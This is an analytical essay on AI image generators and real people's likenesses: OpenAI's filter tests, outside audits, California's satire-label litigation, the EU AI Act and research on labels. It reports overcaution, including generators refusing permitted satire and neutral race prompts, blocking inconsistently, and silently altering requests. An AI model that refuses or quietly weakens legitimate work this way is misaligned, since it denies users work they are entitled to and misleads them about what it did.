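Once a provider allows pictures of a person, it has to judge each request. Suppose the comedian uploads a publicity photograph of the film actor and asks ChatGPT to show the actor in a kitchen with a can of Vantle that reads "Tastes like a signed contract." OpenAI's three checks apply in turn. If the first finds a violation in the written request, the generator never starts. The second examines the photograph and the text together, which is useful because an ordinary portrait and an ordinary sentence can produce a malicious edit.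 If only the third check, on the finished picture, finds a violation, the picture has been generated but the comedian doesn't receive it.

Inspecting the finished image matters because generators add details nobody requested. Chomnalez and Rubinson asked Google's Nano Banana Pro for an MSNBC broadcast reporting a false story about Israel, and it included a real anchor, Nicolle Wallace. They also asked for a hostile social media post by the chief executive of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, without naming her, and the generator added her name. A filter that checked only the requests would have found neither woman's name.

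The generator may also change the request instead of refusing it. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company trained its "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, to turn a forbidden request into a safe one. In October 2026 OpenAI described a version of this for elections. Pearl (2026), in *ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete*, reports that ChatGPT would "cartoonify" pictures that contained election interference or were meant to discourage voting. OpenAI wanted to reduce the risk that people would mistake an invented scene for evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary.

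That seems a sensible compromise for invented political events, because an editorial cartoonist can usually make the point in a drawing. It works less well against false endorsements, because a cartoon of a singer above the words "Vote for Harmon" (a made-up candidate) still suggests that the singer supports Harmon.

Each additional check can stop more fraudsters but can also block more comedians by mistake. OpenAI has not published its error rates, but as a hypothetical example, if three checks each wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate requests and their errors were independent, together they would block nearly 6%.

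### What OpenAI's tests measured

For Images 2.0, released in April 2026, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures of every kind, including violent and sexual ones. The prompts produced 3,112 images in the standard mode. An automated grader judged each image ten times, and by the consensus of those judgments, 685 images (22.0%) broke the company's policy.

OpenAI next asked which of the 685 its safeguards would have caught. The check on the request flagged 529 and the check on the finished image flagged 598. The two checks overlapped on most of these pictures, so together they caught 658 and missed 27.

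Those 27 images were 3.9% of the violations but only 0.9% of all the images. The second percentage is low largely because the generator produced something acceptable 78% of the time, even when the prompt invited a violation. The 3.9% is therefore the better measure of how reliable the filters are.

The choice of percentage matters even more for the thinking mode. It produced fewer images that broke the rules, 464 of 6,944. The checks missed 58 of those, or 12.5%, possibly because the thinking mode had already made the obvious violations harmless and left the filters with harder cases. As a share of all images, the misses came to 0.8%, slightly lower than in the standard mode.

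OpenAI repeated the exercise in September 2026 for Images 2.5, which comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. It again used adversarial prompts, but this time it reported results by subject, with Images 2.0 as a baseline.

| Prompts | Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| All | Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
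| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| "Political" | Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| "Political" | Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| "Political" | Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| "Other" | Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| "Other" | Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| "Other" | Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

The percentages in the political category fit a set of about 282 prompts, in which case they represent one, two and three pictures. Sunburst's apparent threefold safety advantage over Images 2.0 would then be a difference of two pictures. OpenAI reports that none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant and warns that its automated labels may contain errors.

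The "Other" category should be the most relevant to this subject because it includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people, but it also includes religious figures, religious satire, attempts to defeat the safeguards and requests based on uploaded images. OpenAI blocked 23.9% of these prompts on Sunburst, compared with 9.2% of the political ones. The higher rate may come from blocking fake photographs of actors, or from blocking many cartoons about prophets, which would count as a success by OpenAI's standard.

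### The missing false-refusal rate

These tests measure how often OpenAI's system lets a forbidden picture through when someone is trying to get one, but not how often it refuses a permitted joke. In the Images 2.0 test, the grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 images, but OpenAI did not say how many of those its filters would have blocked. In the results for Images 2.5, OpenAI marked a higher rate of blocking as better, which is reasonable for prompts written to cause trouble, but a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

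The omission matters because most users are presumably honest. In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000,000 requests for pictures of real people, of which 1% are deceptive. Its filter catches 96% of the deceptive requests, roughly the rate OpenAI's filter achieved in the standard mode, and wrongly blocks 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Deceptive requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
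| Received | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,600 | 49,500 |
| Allowed | 400 | 940,500 |

The provider could truthfully announce that it stopped 96% of deceptive requests, even though about five out of every six people it refused had done nothing wrong. Legitimate requests far outnumber deceptive ones, so wrongly refusing 5% of them produces more refusals than stopping 96% of the deceptive ones.

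The filter in this example still does more good than harm if a deception is more than about five times as bad as a lost joke. If only one request in 1,000 is deceptive, a deception has to be more than about 52 times as bad. The share of dishonest users, which providers have not published, affects the answer more than small improvements in the filter do.

A provider can also adjust how strict the filter is. Suppose a less strict filter caught 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly blocked 1% of the others. It would let through 600 more deceptive pictures and 39,600 more legitimate ones. The less strict filter would be the better choice unless a deceptive picture were at least 66 times as bad as a wrongly blocked one. A fake investment advertisement might be that bad, but a picture of an actor with an energy drink and no link to a shop probably isn't.

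Refusal rates for other kinds of requests vary widely. Greene and colleagues turned 200 news headlines about American politicians into 400 requests for photographs and sent them to three generators every week for 18 weeks in 2024. OpenAI blocked 17% of them, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. Not every block was a mistake, because some headlines came from unreliable sites and contained ugly accusations.

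The inconsistency was harder to justify. Stability AI blocked almost nothing until two weeks before the election, when its block rate jumped to about 64% without any clear change in policy. The rate stayed high until two weeks after the vote. Across the whole study, there were only three cases of a platform blocking the same request in all 18 weeks. A satirist who met a refusal in October could hardly have worked out the rule.

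More recent generators differ just as much. In *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of requests and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 for 0.3%. Nano Banana 2 refused 44.0% of the prompts about race, including neutral ones such as a request about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. Those prompts came from research on bias, so the rate for everyday requests is probably much lower. But the results show that a filter can refuse harmless requests on sensitive subjects, so cartoonists who address religion or race have reason to worry.

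Refusal rates can also vary by language and country. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) reports that DALL·E 3 refused 72% of political prompts in the Chinese set for mainland China, 52% in the Ukrainian set and 50% in the Russian one, but fewer than 17% for English-speaking countries. OpenAI's newer GPT-Image had a lower refusal rate overall. If DALL·E 3 followed the same pattern with jokes, it would have helped satirists least in some of the countries where mocking the government is most dangerous.

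### What outside audits found

CJR's article on the Tow Center's protest test of October 2025 gives results for five of the six generators.

| Generator | Whom it showed |
|---|---|
| Grok | All fifteen, though its Zohran Mamdani was inaccurate |
| Meta AI | Everyone except Taylor Swift, though its Mamdani was also inaccurate |
| Gemini | Realistic pictures of Biden, Trump, Elon Musk, Swift and Andrew Cuomo, among the figures CJR names |
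| ChatGPT | About half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York |
| Sora | Only people with a cameo that the user had tagged, such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |

Google had been among the most restrictive until it changed its generator that same month, so results like these go out of date quickly. The test shows whom a provider will draw, but it is poorly suited to judging how well the provider makes that decision, because a picture of Cuomo holding a blank sign is neither satire nor an endorsement. Grok's fifteen pictures could all count as failures or as legitimate illustrations, depending on what the users meant to do with them. Another comparison, *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026), tested fourteen models on protected characters and real celebrities and also found that some refused far more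 often than others.

NewsGuard's December 2025 audit tested something closer to false endorsement. Chomnalez and Rubinson gave Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims that had recently spread online, and it illustrated all of them on the first attempt. Nine of the prompts involved public figures, and it drew them every time. Five of the claims concerned major brands, and the pictures included the logos of Coca-Cola, Walmart and Hyundai. None of the examples they describe shows a celebrity recommending a product, but a generator that will put a real politician in a fake news report and a real logo in a fake incident would probably draw that too.

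The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, ran its tests between February and August 2026 and repeated the image prompts in October, shortly before the midterm elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one of six companies had made real safety improvements. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) identifies that company as OpenAI. In October, ChatGPT consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, whereas it had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the earlier tests. Meta AI had become less strict, and produced a fake executive order on voting by mail that it had refused to make in April.

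Ahmed is skeptical of generators that quietly alter a request, as Runway did when it drew a person tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. Ahmed argues that an outright refusal may sometimes be better. A refusal is also more honest with the user. A comedian who receives a clear refusal can try another tool, while one who receives a weakened picture may not know why the joke stopped working.

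A week later, NewsGuard published a much less favorable result for OpenAI. *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that the company's new generator produced pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. In an earlier test, NewsGuard got false images from DALL·E in two of 20 attempts, compared with nine for Midjourney and 16 for Grok. The prompts were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but OpenAI's more permissive rules since 2025 probably account for much of the change.

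NewsGuard's 80% is far higher than the 0.35% in OpenAI's political category because the two figures count different things. OpenAI counts pictures that break its own policy and reach the user, while NewsGuard counts pictures that support a false claim. An unflattering picture of a candidate can support a false claim without breaking OpenAI's policy, especially if OpenAI's grader treats it as political comment. Satire often shows politicians doing things they never did, so an auditor who counted every such picture as a failure would give a good satirical tool a poor score.

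All of these audits look for pictures that a generator should have refused. The most recent evidence of generators wrongly refusing satire is an anecdote. In *AI-Dictatorship*, the columnist Bryxí (2026) describes asking five models for a picture of Elon Musk with a damaged prefrontal cortex, an injury sometimes associated with antisocial behavior. All five refused, and Bryxí took this as evidence that AI would not permit satire in the style of *Charlie Hebdo*.

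One request can't support that conclusion. The models refused on the grounds that Musk very likely does not have the personality disorder in question, and a realistic brain scan with his name on it could pass for a leaked medical record. A drawing of Musk with a tiny rocket in place of his brain would have been a fairer test. Still, five refusals out of five suggest that several companies' systems do badly with jokes that insult a living person's mind.

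A provider could measure its false refusals fairly easily by collecting requests that its policy permits, such as presidents as babies, senators as vending machines and actors in absurd advertisements, and counting how many its system blocks. If the true rate were around 5%, about 1,800 requests would be enough to estimate it to within one percentage point. OpenAI used 3,112 prompts to test how often Images 2.0 made the opposite mistake of allowing images it should have blocked.

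## Whether the law may require satire to carry a label

A label seems to let a provider give a comedian the picture without misleading the audience. In 2024 California tried to require labels on realistic political satire, but a federal judge ruled that it could not. The European Union has required a milder label since August 2026.

### The Harris video

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. It imitated a real Harris advertisement and used an AI copy of her voice to make her call herself "the ultimate diversity hire." Elon Musk shared the video the same day in a post that drew over 100 million views, according to the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California. Two days later,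 Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one should be illegal.

Kohls had put the word "parody" in the video's title, but Musk did not mention it in his post, so most of the audience saw the video without the warning.

On September 17 Newsom signed AB 2839, which applied to people who distributed election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which applied to large platforms. *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), from Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, says they sued within minutes. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a Californian who blogs about politics, later brought their own challenges.

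### What AB 2839 prohibited

AB 2839 covered advertisements and other public messages about elections that contained "materially deceptive" content. Content met that definition if someone had intentionally made or altered it digitally so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record." The law banned such content when it showed:

- a candidate doing or saying something the candidate had not done or said, if this was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects;
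- an elected official or an elections official doing or saying something false in connection with a California election, if this was reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the result;
- voting machines, ballots or polling places in a materially false way, with the same likely effect.

The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some material, lasted until 60 days after it. It applied only to people who distributed the content knowingly and with malice, in the sense used in *Hustler v. Falwell*. Candidates, officials and anyone who had seen the content could sue.

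Satire realistic enough to fit the definition was legal only if it carried a notice that the picture or video "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." The letters had to be at least as large as the largest other text in the picture, and in a video the notice had to stay on screen throughout. On Kohls's video, the notice would have filled the frame. On a picture of a candidate holding a placard, the letters would have had to be as large as the placard's slogan. Kohls's lawyers say the legislature replaced an exemption for satire with this requirement.

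The law on deceptive election pictures would not have covered the best-known false endorsement of that election, the pictures of Taylor Swift endorsing Donald Trump, because Swift was neither a candidate nor an official.

### Judge Mendez's ruling

Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024. He issued his final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, on August 29, 2025.

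Mendez began with *content discrimination*, which means regulating speech because of its subject or message. AB 2839 applied only to speech about candidates, officials and voting. It also favored one viewpoint by punishing fakes that harmed a candidate but not fakes that helped one. A fabricated photograph of a senator kicking a dog could break the law, while one of the senator rescuing a dog would normally be legal. The statute also treated speakers differently, because candidates could post fakes of themselves with a label and broadcasters had their own exemptions.

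California compared AB 2839 to the traditional bans on defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez replied that those claims require actual harm, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be "reasonably likely" and counted harm to a candidate's "electoral prospects" as well as to reputation. He was also troubled that almost any viewer could sue, including over a repost.

The law therefore had to survive *strict scrutiny*, under which the government must show that a restriction serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Mendez accepted that the government had a compelling interest, citing robocalls in early 2024 that used an imitation of Joe Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary.

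California lost because Mendez found that it could have pursued its goal by less restrictive means. He suggested several narrower laws, such as a ban on false statements about when, where or how to vote, or a right to sue only for candidates actually harmed by unprotected falsehoods. He also pointed to existing claims for defamation and invasion of privacy, public education, and fact-checking through X's Community Notes and its chatbot Grok.

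This is the least convincing part of the ruling. A candidate targeted by a fake a week before the vote will not win a defamation case in time, and a correction may not reach the people who saw the fake. But the suggestion of a ban limited to voting procedures is good, because it would have covered the Biden robocalls but not the Harris video.

Mendez then considered the label requirement under the *compelled-speech* doctrine, which holds that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. California argued for the more lenient standard that courts apply to campaign finance disclosures. Mendez rejected it because satirists work in a creative setting, where a required statement changes the work itself. He wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke." He also found the notice far too large, citing a 2019 appeals court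 ruling against a San Francisco health warning that would have taken up 20% of a soft-drink advertisement.

California offered to give up the font-size rule. Mendez replied that the remaining provision would then single out satire for labeling while requiring nothing of malicious fakes, which are more harmful. That is true only because he had already struck down the law's ban on malicious fakes, which had made a label for them unnecessary.

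The ruling gives two reasons against the label. If the problem is size, a legislature can require a smaller label, but if any compulsory label on a political joke has to survive strict scrutiny, even a few small letters in the corner may be unconstitutional. Mendez had been more open to labels in October 2024, when he wrote for the US District Court for the Eastern District of California that a narrowly tailored requirement could be constitutional. He then left in force a requirement that audio-only recordings carry a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes. In 2025 he struck that down too, because it applied only to candidates imitating themselves. Neither order decides whether a state could require a small label on every realistic election fake, whether funny or not.

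Mendez's last objection was that the law was vague. He imagined a satirical video in which a candidate calls for open borders. Such a video, he noted, might attract some voters and repel others, so nobody could say in advance whether it was likely to harm the candidate. When he asked California's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris video that had prompted it, the lawyer took no position.

Mendez's final order is narrow. It bars the attorney general, the secretary of state and people acting with them from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Rickert. On its face, it neither protects other satirists nor binds a private viewer who sues one of them. That viewer would still have to persuade a court that Mendez was wrong.

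### The arguments for the law

The Attorney General of California's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) argues that AB 2839 left most satire alone. No reasonable person would believe that Trump is Superman or that Newsom was the first person on the moon, so pictures of those scenes needed no label. This test resembles the one that protects satire in defamation cases. On this reading, a satirist who was unsure whether a picture was too realistic could add the label as an extra protection.

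California also had a good reason to want the notice on the video itself, because Musk's repost had shown that a label in a title or caption can disappear when someone else shares the work.

The state's argument was weakest on the Harris video. The state had said earlier in the case that a voter could have taken the video for real, and Mendez used this against the claim that the law generally did not cover parody. A satirist who used a realistic voice clone had to add the notice or guess what a jury would think.

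California's defense of its ban also weakened its case for the label. To show that nothing short of a ban would work, the state cited an expert who found that political deepfakes influence people even after they learn the content is false, and it concluded that labeling could not undo the harm. Yet exempting labeled satire made sense only if a labeled fake was safe enough to publish. The state could answer that satire is less harmful to begin with, but that is hard to reconcile with its concern about voters who don't recognize satire.

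The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) filed a brief that supported AB 2839 but took no position on how it applied to Kohls and the other plaintiffs. EPIC argued that a court should not strike down a whole statute unless its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, the standard the Supreme Court had set in 2024. Many applications of the law did not involve jokes. For example, a fake video of an elections official announcing the wrong voting date is close to impersonating a government officer, which the state may punish.

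EPIC's second comparison, to the misuse of someone's name or likeness, bears directly on false endorsements. In 1941 Oregon's highest court let a man sue a business that had signed his name, without permission, to a letter urging the veto of a bill. In 1924 Washington's highest court stopped a political party from falsely implying that a candidate endorsed it. Neither case involved selling a product. Together they suggest that a state can forbid invented political endorsements without asking the courts for a new exception to free speech.

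EPIC also explained why counter-speech, meaning answers and corrections, may fail against a realistic fake. In 2012 the Supreme Court protected a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, partly because anyone could check the claim against a public list of recipients, but there is no such list of everything a candidate has said or done. Someone who doubts a video has to look for other evidence, which may also be fake, and platforms' recommendation systems may never show the correction to the people who saw the original.

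Mendez had an answer to EPIC's first argument. He held that a law that discriminates by viewpoint is invalid in all its applications, so he didn't need to count those that would otherwise be constitutional. That reasoning is strong against California's statute, but it would be much weaker against a law that banned false endorsements of any candidate and let only the person depicted sue.

### The platform law and the appeal

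AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million California users to remove some deceptive election content and label the rest. Platforms had to give users a way to report such content and respond to reports within 36 hours. Officials and candidates who disagreed with the response could go to court.

Mendez struck down AB 2655 without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. He held that section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, overrode it because AB 2655 made platforms liable for failing to remove or label those posts. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) dates the judgment to August 20, 2025. Eight days later, Mendez declined to rule on the satirists' own challenges to AB 2655 because California had agreed not to enforce it against any online service that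 section 230 covers.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19 (No. 25-6138). According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), the state argues that section 230 protects a publisher's discretion, and that AB 2655 left platforms none because they had to obey it. X replies that section 230 prevents states from taking away a platform's choice about what to publish. X's argument seems stronger, since otherwise a state could avoid section 230 by making its orders more rigid.

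The two sides filed their main briefs in January and March 2026, and the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute listed no decision as of August 21. The questions in the answering briefs concern only AB 2655, so a win for California would not by itself revive the satire label requirement. A win for X also wouldn't help an image provider much, because section 230 probably doesn't cover pictures made by the provider's own generator.

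### Hawaii, Minnesota and the 2026 campaigns

In 2024, Hawaii passed a similar law that barred people from recklessly distributing deceptive media about candidates during election season without a disclaimer. The Babylon Bee sued there as well, and on January 30, 2026, in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a federal judge held the law unconstitutional. Two federal trial courts have now rejected laws that required realistic political satire to carry a label, but no appeals court has yet decided the question.

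Minnesota's law is harsher in one way, because a label is not a formal defense. The 2023 statute, amended in 2024, makes it a crime to spread a realistic deepfake of someone without their consent close to an election, if the purpose is to hurt a candidate or influence the result. It covers depictions of anyone, so unlike AB 2839 it could apply to a fabricated endorsement by a singer.

Kohls also challenged that law in September 2024, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it. The judge held that Kohls could not bring the challenge because he labeled his videos as parody, so reasonable viewers would not think they were real and the law did not threaten him. Franson had shared such videos without a label, but she had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal later that year. X Corp. has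 challenged the same law in a separate case.

The Minnesota rulings show that a label can help a satirist even where no law requires one, because it is evidence that the work was not meant to deceive. Kohls's label made his position safer in Minnesota, but it was also the reason he lost his lawsuit. The courts did not rule that the Minnesota law is constitutional.

Other states kept their laws through the 2026 campaigns. By the end of 2025, the advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 28 states with some rule on election deepfakes. Shapanka writes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that, without federal rules or consensus among the states, campaigns and AI developers had to work with rules written for other problems.

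The same picture could therefore be legal in one state and illegal in the next. Suppose a campaign made a realistic still image of an opponent burning a flag. In Florida, a political advertisement with such a picture had to state that generative AI had helped create it. In Texas, the criminal law on election deepfakes covered only videos, so it did not apply to a still image. In Minnesota, sharing the picture could be a crime even with a notice. A campaign that advertised nationally had to follow the strictest state's law or make a different version for each state.

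### The European rule

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as content generated or altered by AI that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An obvious cartoon of a president as a baby therefore needs no disclosure.

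When a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, Article 50(4) still requires the maker to disclose that the work contains AI-generated content, but the maker may do so in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work." Someone who makes a joke as a private hobby has no duty under this article.

The European notice differs from California's in content as well as size. California wanted satirists to announce that they were joking, while the EU only wants them to disclose that they used AI, which leaves the audience to find the joke. A small "AI" in the corner would take very little away from a realistic picture of a minister riding a pig through parliament, but the words "manipulated for purposes of satire" in large letters would weaken it more.

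The word "evidently" is hard to apply. The comedian's Vantle picture probably qualifies for the lighter duty if its slogan is on the can. If the slogan is only in the caption, the post as a whole may be evidently satirical while the picture alone is not. A cautious comedian would put both the joke and the notice in the picture itself.

A voluntary code of practice is supposed to settle such details. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed a common icon based on an abbreviation such as "AI" and allowed it to be placed unobtrusively in creative and satirical works. The Commission planned to finish the code around the middle of 2026. Providers should work from the final version, since the draft's rules on the icon were open to change.

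An American legislature could avoid several of AB 2839's faults by copying Article 50(4). The European rule applies to both flattering and unflattering pictures, is not limited to elections and does not require very large text. American courts might still strike it down, depending on which of Mendez's two reasons against the label other judges accept. If they apply strict scrutiny to any compulsory words on a creative political work, as he did, even the small icon would be hard to defend.

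### Why an advertisement can carry a compulsory notice

American law gives the government much more room to require disclosure in advertising. In 1985 the Supreme Court ruled on an Ohio lawyer's advertisement that promised clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require the missing information. A state may make advertisers include purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

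The reasoning is that commercial speech is valuable mainly because it informs buyers, so an advertiser loses little by having to add a true fact. Satire has a different purpose, and its timing and wording are part of the work. Mendez drew on this distinction in 2024 when he noted that California had not claimed the Harris video was commercial speech. He allowed that some parodies might in effect be commercial but said most are simply humorous art.

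A state could therefore probably require the words "AI-generated image" on Vantle's advertisement. The statement is true, and it addresses a real risk that buyers will think the actor posed for the picture. The label's size would still be limited, because the San Francisco warning that Mendez cited was also for advertisements, and it failed.

In December 2025, New York passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose conspicuously when they knowingly use a "synthetic performer," defined as an invented human who is not recognizable as any real performer. The rule therefore does not cover a fake version of a well-known actor, which falls under the state's consent law instead.

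The Supreme Court has upheld rules that require political advertisements to disclose who paid for them, and EPIC relied on those decisions. But those disclosures identify the speaker, while California's notice described the content and told the audience how to take it. A state law on AI in campaign ads would be more likely to survive a challenge if it covered only paid advertisements and required a short factual statement.

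### What a provider can do in both markets

The First Amendment restricts governments, so it does not stop OpenAI or Google from requiring a label as a condition of using their generators. Mendez's ruling is a good reason for providers to consider the burden on satirists, but it does not give satirists a right to an unlabeled picture.

Article 50 separately requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable way, and the California AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed similar information. The simplest measure that can serve both laws is provenance data in every file, which doesn't change how a joke looks. But it does not meet the European user's duty to tell the audience, because people can't see it.

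The California act requires large providers to offer users the option of adding a visible label. A provider could use the same tool in Europe and switch the label on by default when a professional user there asks for a realistic picture of a real person. For a satirical work, the user should be able to shrink the label and move it, but not to a place where the next person to share the picture will crop it out. The default wording should be "AI-generated" rather than "satire," because the provider knows that the picture is AI-generated, but whether it is satire depends on what the user does with it. A fraudster could also use an official-looking "satire" label to pass off a fake advertisement as a joke.

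An American satirist should be able to omit the visible label, at least where state law allows it and the joke is clear from the picture. For an advertisement, the provider should ask for the depicted person's consent before it offers any label, since a label can't replace consent.

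## Whether labels keep viewers from being misled

A lawful label is useful only if it changes what people conclude from a picture. Researchers have run many experiments on labels for AI-made media, mostly because they worry about misinformation. For a false endorsement, the main question is how many viewers think the person shown agreed to the endorsement, which trademark lawyers have measured for decades.

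### A confusion survey for the Vantle picture

Parties in trademark cases often commission a *confusion survey*. Researchers show one group of likely buyers the disputed advertisement, show a control group a version that lacks only the disputed element, and ask both groups the same questions. Some people in the control group will also give the "confused" answer, because they are guessing or assume that some celebrity is behind every advertisement. Subtracting the control group's rate of confused answers from the first group's gives *net confusion*, the part that the disputed element caused. American courts have often accepted net confusion of about 15% as evidence for plaintiffs, and have usually counted figures below 10% against them.

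In the Vantle picture, the disputed element is the actor's face. The control version would keep the kitchen, the can and the smile but replace the actor with an invented person whom nobody would recognize. Everyone would answer, "Do you think a well-known person has agreed to promote this drink?" To test a label, the researchers would add a third group that sees the actor's picture with the label on it.

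Suppose each group has 200 people and the results are as follows.

| Version shown | Answered yes | Net confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, no label | 48 (24%) | 15 points |
| Actor, with label | 34 (17%) | 8 points |
| Invented person, no label | 18 (9%) | |

The label appears to have cut net confusion nearly in half. But the gain of 7 points comes from a difference of only 14 people, and another sample might have answered differently. The standard error of the difference is

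√(0.24 × 0.76/200 + 0.17 × 0.83/200) ≈ 0.040,

or 4 points. The control group doesn't appear in the formula because its 9% is subtracted from both of the other rates and cancels out. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about −1 to 15 points. The label may have removed all the net confusion, or it may have made things slightly worse.

This survey is too small to test the label. If the true effect were 7 points, a survey of this size would detect it only about four times in ten. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 520 people per group. The survey is large enough to show that the unlabeled picture misleads people, since the interval for those 15 points runs from about 8 to 22. An advertiser could therefore correctly cite this table to say that the label nearly halved confusion, and the actor's lawyer could correctly cite it to say that the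 label had no statistically significant effect.

A control group doesn't remove every distortion. The people Justice Sotomayor warned about, who think every parody needs permission, would say yes to the actor's picture but have no reason to say yes to the invented person's. Subtracting the control group's yes answers therefore doesn't remove theirs. By also asking people why they answered as they did, careful researchers can count this group separately.

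The survey question covers only one of four things a label might change. A viewer first has to notice the label. Someone who notices it may stop believing that the scene happened but still think that the actor endorses the drink. Even a viewer who knows there was no endorsement may like Vantle more after seeing the picture.

### Noticing the label

People notice labels in a laboratory. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska (2026) recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces carried the label "Made with AI" or "Made by a human," and some labels were wrong. Brain responses were the same for real and AI-generated faces, but they varied with the label, which drew attention early. The labels did not change where people looked first.

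In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) put a small banner under a picture in a mock social media post, much as platforms do. Some participants later said they had missed the banner at first, even though each saw only one post. The researchers expect people to miss more labels in a real feed. A screen that covers the picture until the viewer clicks would be hard to overlook, but it would also ruin the timing of a joke.

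### Believing the picture

Wittenberg and colleagues ran the largest experiments on labeled pictures, with 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and 4,356 in December. Each participant saw one post with a picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-generated and misleading. The posts showed politicians, celebrities and religious leaders, among other subjects. Some participants saw the post with no label, and others with one of several labels. After an unrelated task meant to distract them, all participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

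Taken together, the different kinds of labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. A shift of 0.21 would move a typical person from the middle of the unlabeled group to about its 42nd percentile, which is a real effect but leaves many people believing the claim.

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan found something similar in Germany in April 2025. They showed 877 Instagram users six real photographs and six pictures made or altered by AI, all as Instagram posts, and asked whether the event shown had taken place. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI pictures were labeled. A label lowered a picture's rating by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.27 standard deviations. The participants were young, averaging 31, and mostly well educated, so the result may not hold for the people fraudsters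 deceive most easily.

The evidence is mixed. *It Works When It Works*, a preprint on two online experiments with political images, reports that labels convinced people that less human work had gone into a picture, whether or not AI had made it. But the labels didn't affect whether people thought the picture was true or whether they meant to share it. Viewers may have taken the label as information only about how the picture was made and judged the content by other means.

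People also don't always share a post less when they believe it less. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the plain "AI-generated" label had no clear effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment. Each new share of a false endorsement may reach people who see the picture without the label.

### Inferring an endorsement

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a label stops people from believing a fabricated celebrity endorsement. Pawelczyk and colleagues came closest with a picture that falsely showed the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring after his 2024 fight with Jake Paul, suggesting that he supports a cause. But participants judged only whether the event had happened, not whether Tyson supported the cause, and the published effects are averages over all the pictures.

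The results on whether viewers believe a scene is real can't substitute for the missing results on whether they believe the person endorsed the product. A label could in principle eliminate the first belief without affecting the second. Someone who reads "AI-generated" on the Vantle advertisement may correctly conclude that the actor never stood in that kitchen, but still assume that the actor licensed the likeness for a fee. Andrew Cuomo's subway advertisement was both AI-generated and approved, and stars may well like being paid for advertisements they don't have to film. As AI advertising becomes more common, the label will become weaker evidence about whether the person consented.

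A provider or a platform could fill this gap fairly cheaply with an experiment on 2,600 people. They would be divided into five groups of 520, with an unlabeled group, a control group and one group for each of three wordings. Pawelczyk and colleagues spent £2,132 to recruit about 900 people for a survey of roughly ten minutes. At that rate, the experiment would cost a little over £6,000. The sample would be large enough to compare each wording with no label, but not to detect small differences between the wordings.

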